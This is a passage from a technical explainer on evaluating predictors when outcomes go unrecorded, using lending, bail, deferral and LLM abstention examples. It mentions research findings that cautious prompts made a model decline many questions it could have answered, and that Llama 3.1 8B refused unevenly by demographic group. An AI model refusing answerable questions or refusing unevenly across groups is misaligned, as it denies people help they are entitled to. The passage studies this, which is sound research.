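| I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 20% | 45% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% | 36% | 48% |

The selective score rises from 47% to 78%, although the model's underlying accuracy hardly changes. A benchmark that reported only accuracy on answered questions would make the last version look far more knowledgeable than the first. The last version was also so cautious that it declined to answer more than half of the questions it could have answered correctly.

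Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, found the same sensitivity in other models. They gave five models four instructions that encouraged different amounts of caution. Accuracy on answered questions differed between each model's most and least cautious runs by an average of 49% of its mean. They propose an index of how closely a model's chance of refusing a question follows its chance of getting it wrong, and they estimate it by asking refused questions again without the option to decline. This index was much more stable. It measures something different from the counterfactual score, since a model that knows very little can still be good at recognizing what it doesn't know.

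Models do worse on the questions they withhold, but the size of the gap varies widely. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, searched documents before answering. It was correct on 54% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 11% of those it declined and was then made to answer. Such a gap rules out MCAR but not MAR, because the declined questions may have been harder in ways an evaluator could record.

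Forced answers have drawbacks. The second request uses a different prompt, so the model may answer differently than it would have if it had never had the option to decline. This seems to have mattered little in Zong and colleagues' experiments, since accuracy on all questions stayed within about three points across the instructions. Some questions also have no correct answer, so forced answers to them cannot be scored. Pan and colleagues could not compute their index directly on two datasets of such questions and had to mix in answerable ones.

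An evaluator who can't force an answer, for instance because of a company's safeguards, might ask each question many times in case the model sometimes answers. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times to estimate the chance of an answer. Whether repeating questions creates overlap depends on the model. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compares small models with themselves across separate sets of random draws. Its measure of lost refusals ranged from under 1% for the models that refused most consistently to 27% for one whose refusals mostly occurred in a single draw.

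Raising the temperature, which normally makes a model's output more random, doesn't always help either. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), raising it from 0 to 2 affected only two of the models. The other models' answer distributions stayed the same because the services running them didn't apply the setting.

Asking the same question repeatedly creates another problem, even with clean test data. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 4 of 10 runs, it recalls the relevant fact and answers correctly. In the other 6, it doesn't recall the fact and declines, and a forced guess would be wrong. The chance of an answer is 40%, so positivity holds. But the model is always right when it answers, so the formula would score it at 100% instead of the correct 40%. MAR fails because the same random draw affects both the answer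 and the decision to give it. Choe and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the base classifier always makes the same prediction for the same input, so only the abstention is random.

Adjusting for each question's difficulty would not solve this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats a model's confidence and a question's difficulty as separate influences on abstention. The evaluator would need a record of what happened in each run, and could get one by having the model commit to an answer before deciding whether to reveal it. This would restore the order that Choe and colleagues assume.

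In some evaluations, declining is part of the behavior under study. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) concerns tests for social bias that discard refusals and score only the remaining responses. Llama 3.1 8B refused at different rates depending on the group mentioned in the prompt, which these tests can't detect. The effect appeared in two datasets, but only in this model, and part of it may reflect caution about sanctions in prompts that mention North Korea. A counterfactual score would show whether the withheld responses were biased, but an evaluator would also have to report refusal rates by group to show whether people from one group got fewer answers.

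### Handing the case to an expert or another model

Many systems pass their uncertain cases to a person instead of leaving them unanswered, an approach computer scientists call learning to defer. The counterfactual score then measures only how the model would perform without the expert. Deciding whether deferral is worthwhile requires comparing the expert with the model on the deferred cases.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the model's predictions are also available for deferred cases, so evaluators can compare the model with the human expert directly. For example, a platform that sends difficult posts to human moderators can run its model on those posts in the background and compare how often each was right. The gain in the whole system's accuracy equals the share of cases deferred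 multiplied by the expert's average advantage on them.

They applied this to several deferral methods and five datasets. On chest X-rays, when the model kept about 80% of the cases, the human's accuracy on the rest was 21 percentage points higher than the model's. By the formula above, this raised the whole system's accuracy by about 4 points. The human's advantage was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero for female patients. On galaxy images, deferral reduced accuracy at most settings because the model was more accurate than the people.

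In the other situation, the evaluator doesn't have the model's predictions for deferred cases, for example because each run is expensive or the owner won't release them. Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for deferral systems, which normally use a fixed threshold, so they use a regression discontinuity design at that threshold. The design works better here than at the lender's cutoff because the expert's score is available on the side where the model's is missing. If neither the expert's nor the model's average accuracy jumps at the threshold, a jump in the system's accuracy measures the difference between their accuracies there.

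But the method measures that difference only at the threshold. It can help a hospital decide whether to defer slightly more or slightly fewer cases, but it can't show how the model would do on all the cases it now defers. In simulated data, the human was 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold when the model kept 20% of cases, and 49 points more accurate when it kept 60%. The difference was close to zero at 40% to 50%, where the whole system did best. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The assumption that accuracy doesn't jump for other reasons can't be verified, although some data can refute it.

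The second decision-maker can also be another model. In a cascade, a cheap model handles easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. Choe and colleagues treat this as two abstaining classifiers whose chances of answering add up to one. The two counterfactual scores measure how the company would do with only the cheap model or only the expensive one. Estimating both requires that every kind of case have some chance of going to each model, which a fixed threshold rules out.

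Companies that run language models often use a router, a program that picks one of several models for each query. Their logs record only the chosen model's result, which *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes as a problem of unobserved outcomes. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on such logs using a doubly robust estimator. They assume positivity for every model and MAR given the query's recorded features. MAR is plausible if the old router used only those features, but positivity fails if it always sent the same kind of query to the same model.

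The alternative is to run every model on every query. Tsiourvas and colleagues consider this too expensive to do routinely, partly because new models appear so quickly. But an evaluator can still pay to get the missing result for a single question, whereas the lender can't go back and grant an old loan.

That advantage largely disappears when models work as agents over many steps. A different model might open another file or run another command at step three, which would change everything after it. *The Replay Gap* (2026) shows that scoring routers against results collected in advance, which can work for single questions, does not carry over to agents. Weighting the logged runs doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent's actions are free text and the logged model had almost no chance of producing most of the actions another model would take. To find out how the other model would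 have done, the evaluator has to run it from the point of the switch.

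## What do decision-makers of differing leniency reveal?

A court can't hold the same bail hearing twice with different judges, but it can send similar defendants to different judges. If cases are assigned at random, a defendant whom one judge jailed might have been released by another. Chen and colleagues say this is why data from several decision-makers help, since some of the outcomes missing from one judge's records are available for similar defendants in another's.

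Random assignment balances applicant traits across decision-makers, including traits that the files don't record. If a lender randomly assigns applicants to two loan officers, both will see about the same share of evasive applicants, even if no one records evasiveness. When the lenient officer accepts people whom the strict one would have rejected, whether those people repay is evidence about the strict officer's missing outcomes, and the lender doesn't have to assume that outcomes are missing at random (MAR).

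This works best if decision-makers differ a lot in leniency, and judges often do. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others just 50%. Partly as a result, young defendants who had missed four or more court dates were about as likely to be released (50%) as older defendants who had missed one, although the young defendants were much more likely to miss another.

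### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method called contraction, which they proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It takes the decisions of the most lenient judge and uses a model to make them stricter:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose this judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, 90 of whom missed their court date.
2. Choose a lower release rate at which to evaluate the model, such as 80%.
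3. Rank the 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and remove the riskiest 100, which leaves 800.
4. Count the failures among those 800 and divide by all 1,000 cases. If 40 of the 100 removed defendants had missed their court date, 50 failures remain, and the failure rate is 5%.

The denominator includes jailed defendants, so any judge can lower this rate by jailing more people. A fair comparison therefore holds the release rate fixed. Suppose a stricter judge also heard 1,000 randomly assigned cases, released 800 defendants and had 70 failures:

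| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Lenient judge's cases after contraction | 800 | 50 | 5% |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 70 | 7% |

The model seems better than the stricter judge at choosing which additional people to jail. But the standard error of the two-point difference is about 1.1 points, so a real study would need to include more cases or pool several judges.

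The 5% is exactly right for one policy, in which the lenient judge decides first and the model can then jail more people but can't release anyone. Every outcome under that policy is recorded, as with the earlier check on loan officers that could only reject applicants. However, the 5% is partly due to the lenient judge, who may have used impressions from the hearing to jail the 100 most dangerous defendants.

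Suppose a model working alone would release 30 of those 100 because it ranks them among the 800 safest defendants. To keep releases at 800, it has to jail 130 of the people the judge released, instead of 100. If 4 of the 30 extra people it jails had failed, 46 known failures remain among the 770 people whom both would release. The judge jailed the other 30 people the model would release, so anywhere from 0 to 30 of them might have missed their court date. The model's failure rate is therefore between 4.6% and 7.6%. It is lower than the stricter judge's if fewer than 24 of those 30 would have failed, but we can't tell from the data whether that is true.

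Contraction also can't evaluate release rates above that of the most lenient judge. This may not matter much if some judges are very lenient. *Simple rules for complex decisions* estimates that a short risk score could raise the share of defendants released without bail from 69% to 84%, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13% to 14%. The most lenient judges release more than 84% of defendants without bail.

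De-Arteaga and colleagues add that methods based on leniency don't help with defendants whom every judge jails.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to 758,027 New York City bail decisions from arrests between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict missed court dates from current charge, criminal record and age.

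Some of the evidence doesn't depend on missing outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have had good reasons to release some of these people, but on average they weren't good at telling which of them would appear in court.

To apply contraction, the researchers grouped the judges into fifths by leniency and started from the cases of the most lenient fifth. The stricter groups jailed more people and had fewer missed court dates. Using the model to choose whom else to jail could have achieved the same reductions with only about half as many additional people jailed. If the model had been used to choose as many additional people as the stricter judges jailed, the reductions would have been about three-quarters larger.

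The study's best-known figures come from a different simulation, in which the model decides every case. The model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These figures rest on weaker evidence than the contraction results, because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar recorded facts, which assumes MAR. They also checked how the gains would change if jailed defendants were riskier than those released defendants.

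Other researchers have filled in outcomes in the same way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and assumed that detained people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same risk score. The review also describes a more cautious method, in which researchers take the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail and simulate their outcomes under several assumptions.

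Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge who jails someone likely to appear in court but also likely to hurt a witness would look mistaken in a study of missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore examined other outcomes and found that their simulated policies could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. But in these simulations the model's decisions are final. To learn what happens when judges see a model's advice and can ignore it, a court can randomize who gets the advice.

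### Decision-makers as instruments

Chen and colleagues describe contraction as a heuristic and treat the decision-maker, Z, as an instrument. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

- **Relevance:** among cases with the same X, some decision-makers accept more than others.
- **Independence:** given X, who gets a case is unrelated to its outcome Y and to any unrecorded factors U.
- **Exclusion:** the decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only by accepting or rejecting the case.

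Evaluators can check relevance by comparing acceptance rates across decision-makers. Random assignment guarantees independence, but courts rarely assign each case at random. In New York, the judge a defendant gets depends on the time and place of arrest. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) therefore compares cases from the same court and period. Within those groups, judges' caseloads were balanced on every recorded characteristic of the defendants and charges. This balance supports independence but can't rule out differences in unrecorded characteristics.

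Chen and colleagues say that exclusion holds automatically, because the decision and the true outcome together determine what is recorded. But this assumes that each case has a single outcome under acceptance, whoever accepts it, which is false if one officer's advice helps borrowers repay. Arnold and colleagues need the same assumption for New York, that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and they cite earlier studies that support it.

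### From two officers to a single answer

Suppose that in a later year the lender randomly sends each applicant with irregular income to one of two officers. The strict officer accepts 50% of applicants and the lenient one accepts 80%. Defaults equal 4% of all the strict officer's cases and 12% of all the lenient officer's cases, counting rejected applicants in the denominators. Chen and colleagues' formula divides the difference in accepted-and-defaulted shares by the difference in acceptance shares:

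(12% − 4%) / (80% − 50%) = 26.7%.

With more than two decision-makers, the formula uses covariances:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov((1 − R) × Y, Z | X) / Cov(1 − R, Z | X).

The three instrument conditions aren't enough to make this the default rate of all applicants. Let g(U) be how much more likely the lenient officer is than the strict one to accept an applicant with unrecorded facts U, and let d(U) be that applicant's risk of default. We also need g and d to be uncorrelated. The difference between the two officers in the share of applicants who are accepted and then default is the average of g(U) × d(U). If g and d are uncorrelated, this equals the average of g times the average of d. Dividing by the average of g, which is the 30-point difference in acceptance, then leaves the average risk of default.

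The extra condition is therefore that the lenient officer's additional leniency is unrelated to risk. Chen and colleagues call this "no unmeasured common effect modifiers" and prove that the formula is correct exactly when the condition holds. In the first of their three examples, X contains everything needed to predict the outcome. In the second, the unrecorded factors that influence decisions are independent of those that influence outcomes. MAR already holds in both, so the lender could get the right answer without comparing officers.

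Only the third example goes beyond MAR. It requires every officer's chance of accepting an applicant to be the sum of two parts: one that varies by officer but depends only on X, and one that depends on the unrecorded facts but is the same for all officers. Take the 250 evasive and 150 frank applicants from earlier, with default risks of 60% and 20%, so that the true default rate is 45%. The table shows how two pairs of officers might treat them:

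| | Accepts evasive | Accepts frank | Accepted, all | Accepted and defaulted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, strict | 10% | 50% | 25% | 7.5% |
| First pair, lenient | 30% | 70% | 45% | 16.5% |
| Second pair, strict | 4% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Second pair, lenient | 16% | 80% | 40% | 12% |

In the first pair, the lenient officer is 20 percentage points more likely to accept either type, and the formula gives 9/20, or 45%, which is correct. In the second pair, the lenient officer is four times as likely to accept either type, which adds 12 points for evasive applicants but 60 points for frank ones. The formula gives 9/30, or 30%, which is too low because most of the additional borrowers are frank. The second pair passed the earlier test of MAR, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that the formula is correct either.

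If every officer rejects all evasive applicants, the comparison contains no information about those applicants. The officers then differ only in how many frank applicants they accept, so the formula returns the frank applicants' 20%.

The formula's estimate can also be imprecise, because it divides by the difference in acceptance rates. A 30-point difference multiplies the sampling error in the numerator by about 3, and a 5-point difference multiplies it by 20. In the original example, with 500 applicants per officer, the standard error is already about 6 points.

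### What survives without the extra condition

Without the extra condition, the lender can still put limits on the default rate. Each officer's caseload is a random sample of the same applicants, so each has the same true default rate. That rate is at least the share of the officer's cases that were accepted and defaulted, and at most that share plus the share rejected. The strict officer's cases therefore put it between 4% and 54%, and the lenient officer's between 12% and 32%. Both ranges must contain the true rate, so the lender takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits, which gives 12% to 32%.

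Here the strict officer adds no information, because the lenient officer's range lies entirely inside the strict officer's. Suppose instead that the strict officer accepts 60% of applicants, and that accepted applicants who default make up 15% of that officer's cases, while the lenient officer's figures are still 80% and 12%. The ranges are then 15% to 55% and 12% to 32%, which overlap from 15% to 32%. The lower limit is 15% rather than 12% because the strict officer accepted more people who defaulted.

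For this second set of figures, the formula for a single answer gives (12% − 15%) / (80% − 60%) = −15%. A negative default rate is impossible, so unless sampling error explains it, at least one of the assumptions is false. The instrument conditions may still hold, because the two ranges overlap. Ranges that didn't overlap would refute them. This would happen if, for example, the strict officer's defaults were 35% of all cases, which is above the lenient officer's upper limit of 32%. The lender would then know that assignment wasn't random or that the officers affected repayment in some other way.

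Chen and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data and the instrument conditions. The bounds extend earlier results by Manski and by Balke and Pearl to more decision-makers and more kinds of outcome. The lender can narrow the bounds if it knows something about individual risks. For example, if no applicant's risk of default exceeds 60%, at most 60% of the lenient officer's rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the upper bound falls from 32% to 24%.

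A range for the default rate can be enough to choose a prediction. The lender's automatic rule predicts default for everyone with irregular income, so its accuracy in this group equals the group's default rate. With the first set of figures, the rule is right at most 32% of the time, and predicting repayment would be right at least 68% of the time. The lender should change the prediction even though it doesn't know the exact default rate.

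Chen and colleagues train models on this principle by minimizing the largest error the bounds allow. They tested the approach on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers who accepted or rejected the loans based partly on an unrecorded factor, then hid the outcomes of the rejected loans. Weighting accepted cases by their recorded facts did about as well as ignoring the selection. The methods that used differences between officers predicted better, and their advantage grew as the unrecorded factor became more important. The method based on bounds did better than the one based on the single-answer formula, even when the simulated officers satisfied the extra condition. The researchers suggest that the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

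### When lenient judges are not just more lenient

People often assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. Under monotonicity, even if the extra condition fails, the lender's 26.7% is the default rate of the applicants whom the lenient officer would accept and the strict one would reject.

Monotonicity fails if decision-makers also differ in skill. In the example that gave −15%, the strict officer had 150 defaults per 1,000 applicants and the lenient one had 120. If assignment was random, the lenient officer must have rejected at least 30 future defaulters per 1,000 whom the strict officer would have accepted. The lenient officer seems better at spotting bad risks.

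A negative default rate is obviously wrong, but differences in the officers' skill can also distort a plausible one. In the example that gave 26.7%, suppose the lenient officer rejects 50 of the 500 applicants per 1,000 whom the strict officer would accept, and that all 50 would have repaid. To reach 800 acceptances, the lenient officer must then have accepted 350 other applicants, not 300. Those 350 account for the 80 additional defaults, so their default rate is 22.9%, even though the lender's files would look the same as in the original example.

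In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found that radiologists differ in skill as well as in how readily they diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if the only difference were how readily they diagnose. The researchers attribute 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions to skill, and they warn that studies that use the decision-maker as an instrument can be badly misleading if they ignore it.

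Contraction is affected less directly. The failure rate at 80% release is still correct for the lenient judge's decisions combined with the model's added detentions. But if the lenient judge is unusually good at choosing whom to jail, adding the same model to another lenient judge's decisions would give a higher failure rate.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

A judge who released every defendant would have no missing outcomes. If that judge heard a random sample of cases, the misconduct rate in them would be an unbiased estimate of the rate for all defendants. Arnold and colleagues call a judge who releases almost everyone "supremely lenient". New York has no such judge, but many judges there release a large share of defendants, and some release 85% or more. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit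 a curve and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

This approach doesn't require monotonicity or a model of how judges decide. It requires the curve to have the right shape between the most lenient judges and 100%. The lender's first two officers show how much the shape can matter. The strict officer's borrowers default at 8% (4 out of 50) and the lenient officer's at 15% (12 out of 80). A straight line through these points reaches 19.7% at full acceptance. Other assumptions give different answers from the same data:

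| Assumption | Default rate, all applicants | Implied rate among the 20% the lenient officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants are as risky as the additional ones the lenient officer accepts | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| The default rate among accepted applicants rises in a straight line | 19.7% | 38.3% |
| Additional leniency is unrelated to risk | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Instrument conditions only | 12% to 32% | 0% to 100% |

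The first row assumes monotonicity, which makes the "additional" applicants a well-defined group. The range in the last row is as wide as the lenient officer's rejection rate, so the choice of curve would matter much less if one officer accepted 95% of applicants.

Extrapolation can still give the wrong answer if judges' skill is correlated with their leniency. Suppose 25% of all defendants would fail if released. A skilled judge releases 70% of defendants, and 15% of those released fail. An unskilled judge releases 90% at random, and 25% of those released fail, which matches the rate for all defendants. A straight line through these two points predicts a 30% failure rate at full release. With many judges, skill that is unrelated to leniency mostly adds scatter around the curve, but more data would not remove the error in this example because the skilled judge is also the stricter one.

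### Discrimination in New York's bail predictions

Extrapolation makes it possible to test whether an algorithm treats Black and white defendants with the same true risk alike. The test depends partly on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is not observed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) shows that evaluators can account for these missing outcomes with two averages for each race, without knowing each person's outcome. The first is the share of defendants who would commit misconduct (miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime) if released. The second is the share who would commit misconduct if released and whom the algorithm would release.

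They extrapolated both averages from 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 27% and 34% of those who were released. Given release rates of 76% and 69%, this implies that about 59% of jailed white defendants and 65% of jailed Black defendants would have committed misconduct. If the extrapolation is right, judges were fairly good at choosing whom to jail, though the model in the earlier New York study suggests they could have done better.

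The algorithm under evaluation predicted misconduct without using race. At a release rate of 73%, the city's actual rate, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler algorithm produced a gap of 6.7 points. Most of the difference came from people who would commit misconduct. The extrapolated averages imply that the first algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants in this group but only 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

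Selective labels had little effect on this measure. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The 2024 study found that the missing outcomes mattered much more for accuracy. The researchers trained a conventional model on released defendants, using 12 recorded facts other than race. It gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, partly because the Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Biased policing could produce such a difference in convictions.

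Arnold and colleagues then used the extrapolated averages to fit the model to all defendants, including those in jail. This reduced its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. They next adjusted each recorded fact to remove the difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This eliminated the gap and still left the error 12.1% below that of the conventional model. The adjustment uses race explicitly, and the researchers say its legal standing is unclear.

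The gain in accuracy is an estimate, because no one observed how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues calculated both models' errors from the same extrapolated averages they used to fit the new model. They got similar results with other ways of extrapolating, but if all the extrapolations are wrong between the most lenient judges' release rates and full release, the estimated improvement will be wrong too.

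## What can be said when unrecorded reasons drove the decisions?

Many evaluators can't compare randomly assigned decision-makers, because only one person decided or nobody recorded who did. If unrecorded facts influenced the decisions, the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption fails too, and the records don't determine a single answer. They still rule out many answers, because each rejected applicant would have either defaulted or repaid.

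Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, 84 borrowed and defaulted. If none of the 360 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the overall default rate is 8.4%. If all of them would have, it is 44.4%. The automatic rule was right about 516 accepted applicants, so its accuracy is 51.6% if it is wrong about everyone the officers rejected and 87.6% if it is right about all of them. For any score between 0 and 1, these worst-case bounds are

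P(R = 0) × E[S | R = 0] ≤ E[S] ≤ P(R = 0) × E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1).

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates the bounds with an example from Charles Manski's 1989 paper. Researchers want to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later, but they can find only some of the people they first interviewed. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran had already used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often so wide. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey returned to the problem in 1954 but analyzed missing answers and sampling error together, whereas Manski separated them.

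More data of the same kind would reduce the standard errors of the two ends of the lender's default range, which are now 0.9 and 1.6 points, but would not narrow the range itself, because its width is the rejected share, 36 percentage points. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows the same thing in simulations of a measure of large prediction errors. As the number of cases rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the reported interval fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

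Worst-case bounds can settle a question if decision-makers rejected few cases or if the value that matters lies outside the bounds. The lender can be sure that fewer than half of its applicants would default, but it can't tell whether the rule does much better than a coin toss.

### Limiting the hidden difference

Rambachan and colleagues provide a way to assume less than MAR but more than nothing. They define δ(x) as the difference in bad-outcome rates between rejected and accepted cases with the same recorded facts:

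δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X = x).

Among cases with covariates x, a share p(x) has the accepted rate and the remaining 1 − p(x) has the accepted rate plus δ(x). The true rate is therefore

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X = x) + (1 − p(x)) × δ(x).

For the lender, this is 10% + 0.10 × δ for steady income and 30% + 0.75 × δ for irregular income. Under MAR, δ is zero for both groups and the overall rate is 18%, as before. With no assumption, δ can range from −10 to 90 points for steady income and from −30 to 70 points for irregular income, so the overall rate can again range from 8.4% to 44.4%. The evaluator can choose any limits on δ between these two cases.

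One simple choice is to limit the ratio of the two rates. Suppose the lender assumes that rejected applicants would default at least as often as accepted applicants with the same type of income, but no more than twice as often. Then δ is at most 10 percentage points for steady income and 30 for irregular income, and the overall default rate is between 18% and 27.6%. Credit analysts have long made rougher adjustments of this kind by scaling up the default rate of accepted applicants.

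Other methods assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the decision, rather than on how much the outcomes differ. Rambachan and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to judge when people made the decisions, and they show how to translate several of them into limits on outcomes.

The result also depends on whether the assumption limits probabilities or odds. Mansouri limits the odds of a bad outcome, which are its probability divided by the probability of a good one. Doubling the odds of default raises a 30% risk to 46%, while doubling the probability raises it to 60%. If the rejected applicants' odds are between one and two times those of accepted ones, the lender's overall default rate is between 18% and 23.3%. On either scale, if no accepted applicant of some kind defaulted, the assumption also rules out defaults among rejected applicants of that kind, because any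 multiple of zero is zero.

### Why recall is harder to bound than accuracy

The same limits give ranges for the rule's performance:

| | MAR | Rejected default 1 to 2 times as often | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 18.0% | 18.0% to 27.6% | 8.4% to 44.4% |
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 65.4% to 75.0% | 51.6% to 87.6% |
| Recall | 66.7% | 64.5% to 77.8% | 20.8% to 85.9% |
| False alarm rate | 34.1% | 26.0% to 34.4% | 11.4% to 43.2% |
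| Precision | 30.0% | 30.0% to 52.5% | 7.5% to 82.5% |

Accuracy is easier to bound than recall because its denominator is always 1,000. The evaluator can take the worst allowed outcome for each rejected applicant and add up the results. Recall is the number of defaulters the rule catches divided by the number of all defaulters, and the missing outcomes affect both numbers. Under the middle assumption, the rule catches between 120 and 210 defaulters out of a total between 180 and 276. Dividing 120 by 276 and 210 by 180 gives a range of 43% to 117%, but this combines incompatible assumptions, because every defaulter the rule catches also counts toward the total.

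The correct lower limit comes from assuming as few defaults as possible among applicants the rule flags and as many as possible among the others, which gives 120 / (120 + 66). The reverse assumption gives the upper limit, 210 / (210 + 60). The false alarm rate has the same problem, with repayers in place of defaulters. When a model gives scores rather than yes-or-no predictions, the combination that gives each limit is less obvious, but Rambachan and colleagues show that it can be found by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

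Recall is also harder to estimate from a finite sample. For accuracy, an estimator similar to the doubly robust one reduces the effect of errors in the estimated default rates. But for recall, those errors also change the limits of the search used to compute the bounds, so the estimated bounds can approach the true ones more slowly.

### Breakdown levels

As with the smoothness limits earlier, an evaluator can calculate the breakdown level, which is how large the hidden difference would have to be before a conclusion no longer follows. Suppose again that the lender can afford to accept everyone if no more than 25% would default. If rejected applicants default up to Γ times as often as similar accepted ones, the highest possible overall default rate is 18% + 9.6 × (Γ − 1), in percentage points, which reaches 25% when Γ is about 1.73. The lender then has to judge whether its officers could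 have been that good at spotting bad risks.

Different conclusions from the same data have different breakdown levels. The claim that the rule is at least 65% accurate holds until Γ reaches 2.67, because only defaults among the 60 rejected applicants with steady income can lower the rule's accuracy. This assumes that rejected applicants are never safer than accepted ones. If rejected applicants with irregular income would default only half as often as accepted ones, accuracy could fall to 61.5% even with no extra defaults among people with steady income.

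An evaluator can't learn from a breakdown level which values of Γ are realistic. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that researchers set such limits ad hoc and often get very loose bounds. Their alternative applies when a hospital's own data contain the facts that drove selection, but data on the wider population fully cover only some of them. For the others, the method assumes the values that would make the model perform worst.

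The lender could reason similarly if it had recorded evasiveness for its borrowers but not for the people it rejected. Among borrowers with irregular income in the earlier example, 60% of the evasive ones and 20% of the frank ones defaulted. If evasiveness was the only unrecorded reason for rejection, the default rate of rejected applicants with irregular income must lie between 20% and 60%. If MAR also holds for applicants with steady income, the overall default rate is between 15% and 27%. To use these bounds, the lender has to know what its officers were reacting to, but it no longer has to choose Γ.

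### An Australian bank's loan applications

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The rest include applications where the applicant declined the bank's offer.

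The researchers first compared two risk scores. One predicted default among funded applications, and the other, more cautious score was the highest possible risk if unfunded applicants default at most twice as often as funded ones with the same recorded facts. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest scores, switching between the two would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The ranking changes partly because the cautious score adds more risk for the kinds of applicants the bank rarely funded. For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the same calculation raises the risk from 10% to 11% for applicants with steady income, but from 30% to 52.5% for those with irregular income.

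The paper then evaluates a conventional score trained on funded loans. Its AUC was 0.637 under MAR, but could range from 0.575 to 0.705 if unfunded applicants might default up to 1.5 times as often. Its prediction error was 0.143 under MAR, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if they might default up to twice as often. The paper calls this error the mean squared error, but it is probably the root mean squared error. With 2% defaults, predicting 2% for everyone would give a mean squared error of only about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14.

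The error was larger for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those with above-median incomes (0.136). The ranges for the two groups start to overlap only when unfunded applicants might default at least 1.69 times as often as similar funded ones. Beyond that level, the data no longer show a difference, though there may still be one. The AUCs were almost equal under MAR, at 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher incomes, and their ranges already overlapped at a limit of 1.25. A group with more defaults tends to have larger squared errors even when a score ranks its members equally well, which may explain why the groups differed more in error than in AUC.

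The researchers assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as similar funded ones. This is plausible for people the bank refused, but less so for people who turned the bank down, since some of them probably had better offers elsewhere. If many unfunded applicants were safer than the funded ones, the true values could lie outside the reported ranges, and the breakdown level of 1.69 would be too high.

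### Proxy outcomes

Evidence about rejected applicants can replace a guess about δ. A lender might, for example, see whether every applicant, including those it rejected, defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy, assuming it matches the true outcome equally often for accepted and rejected applicants with the same X.

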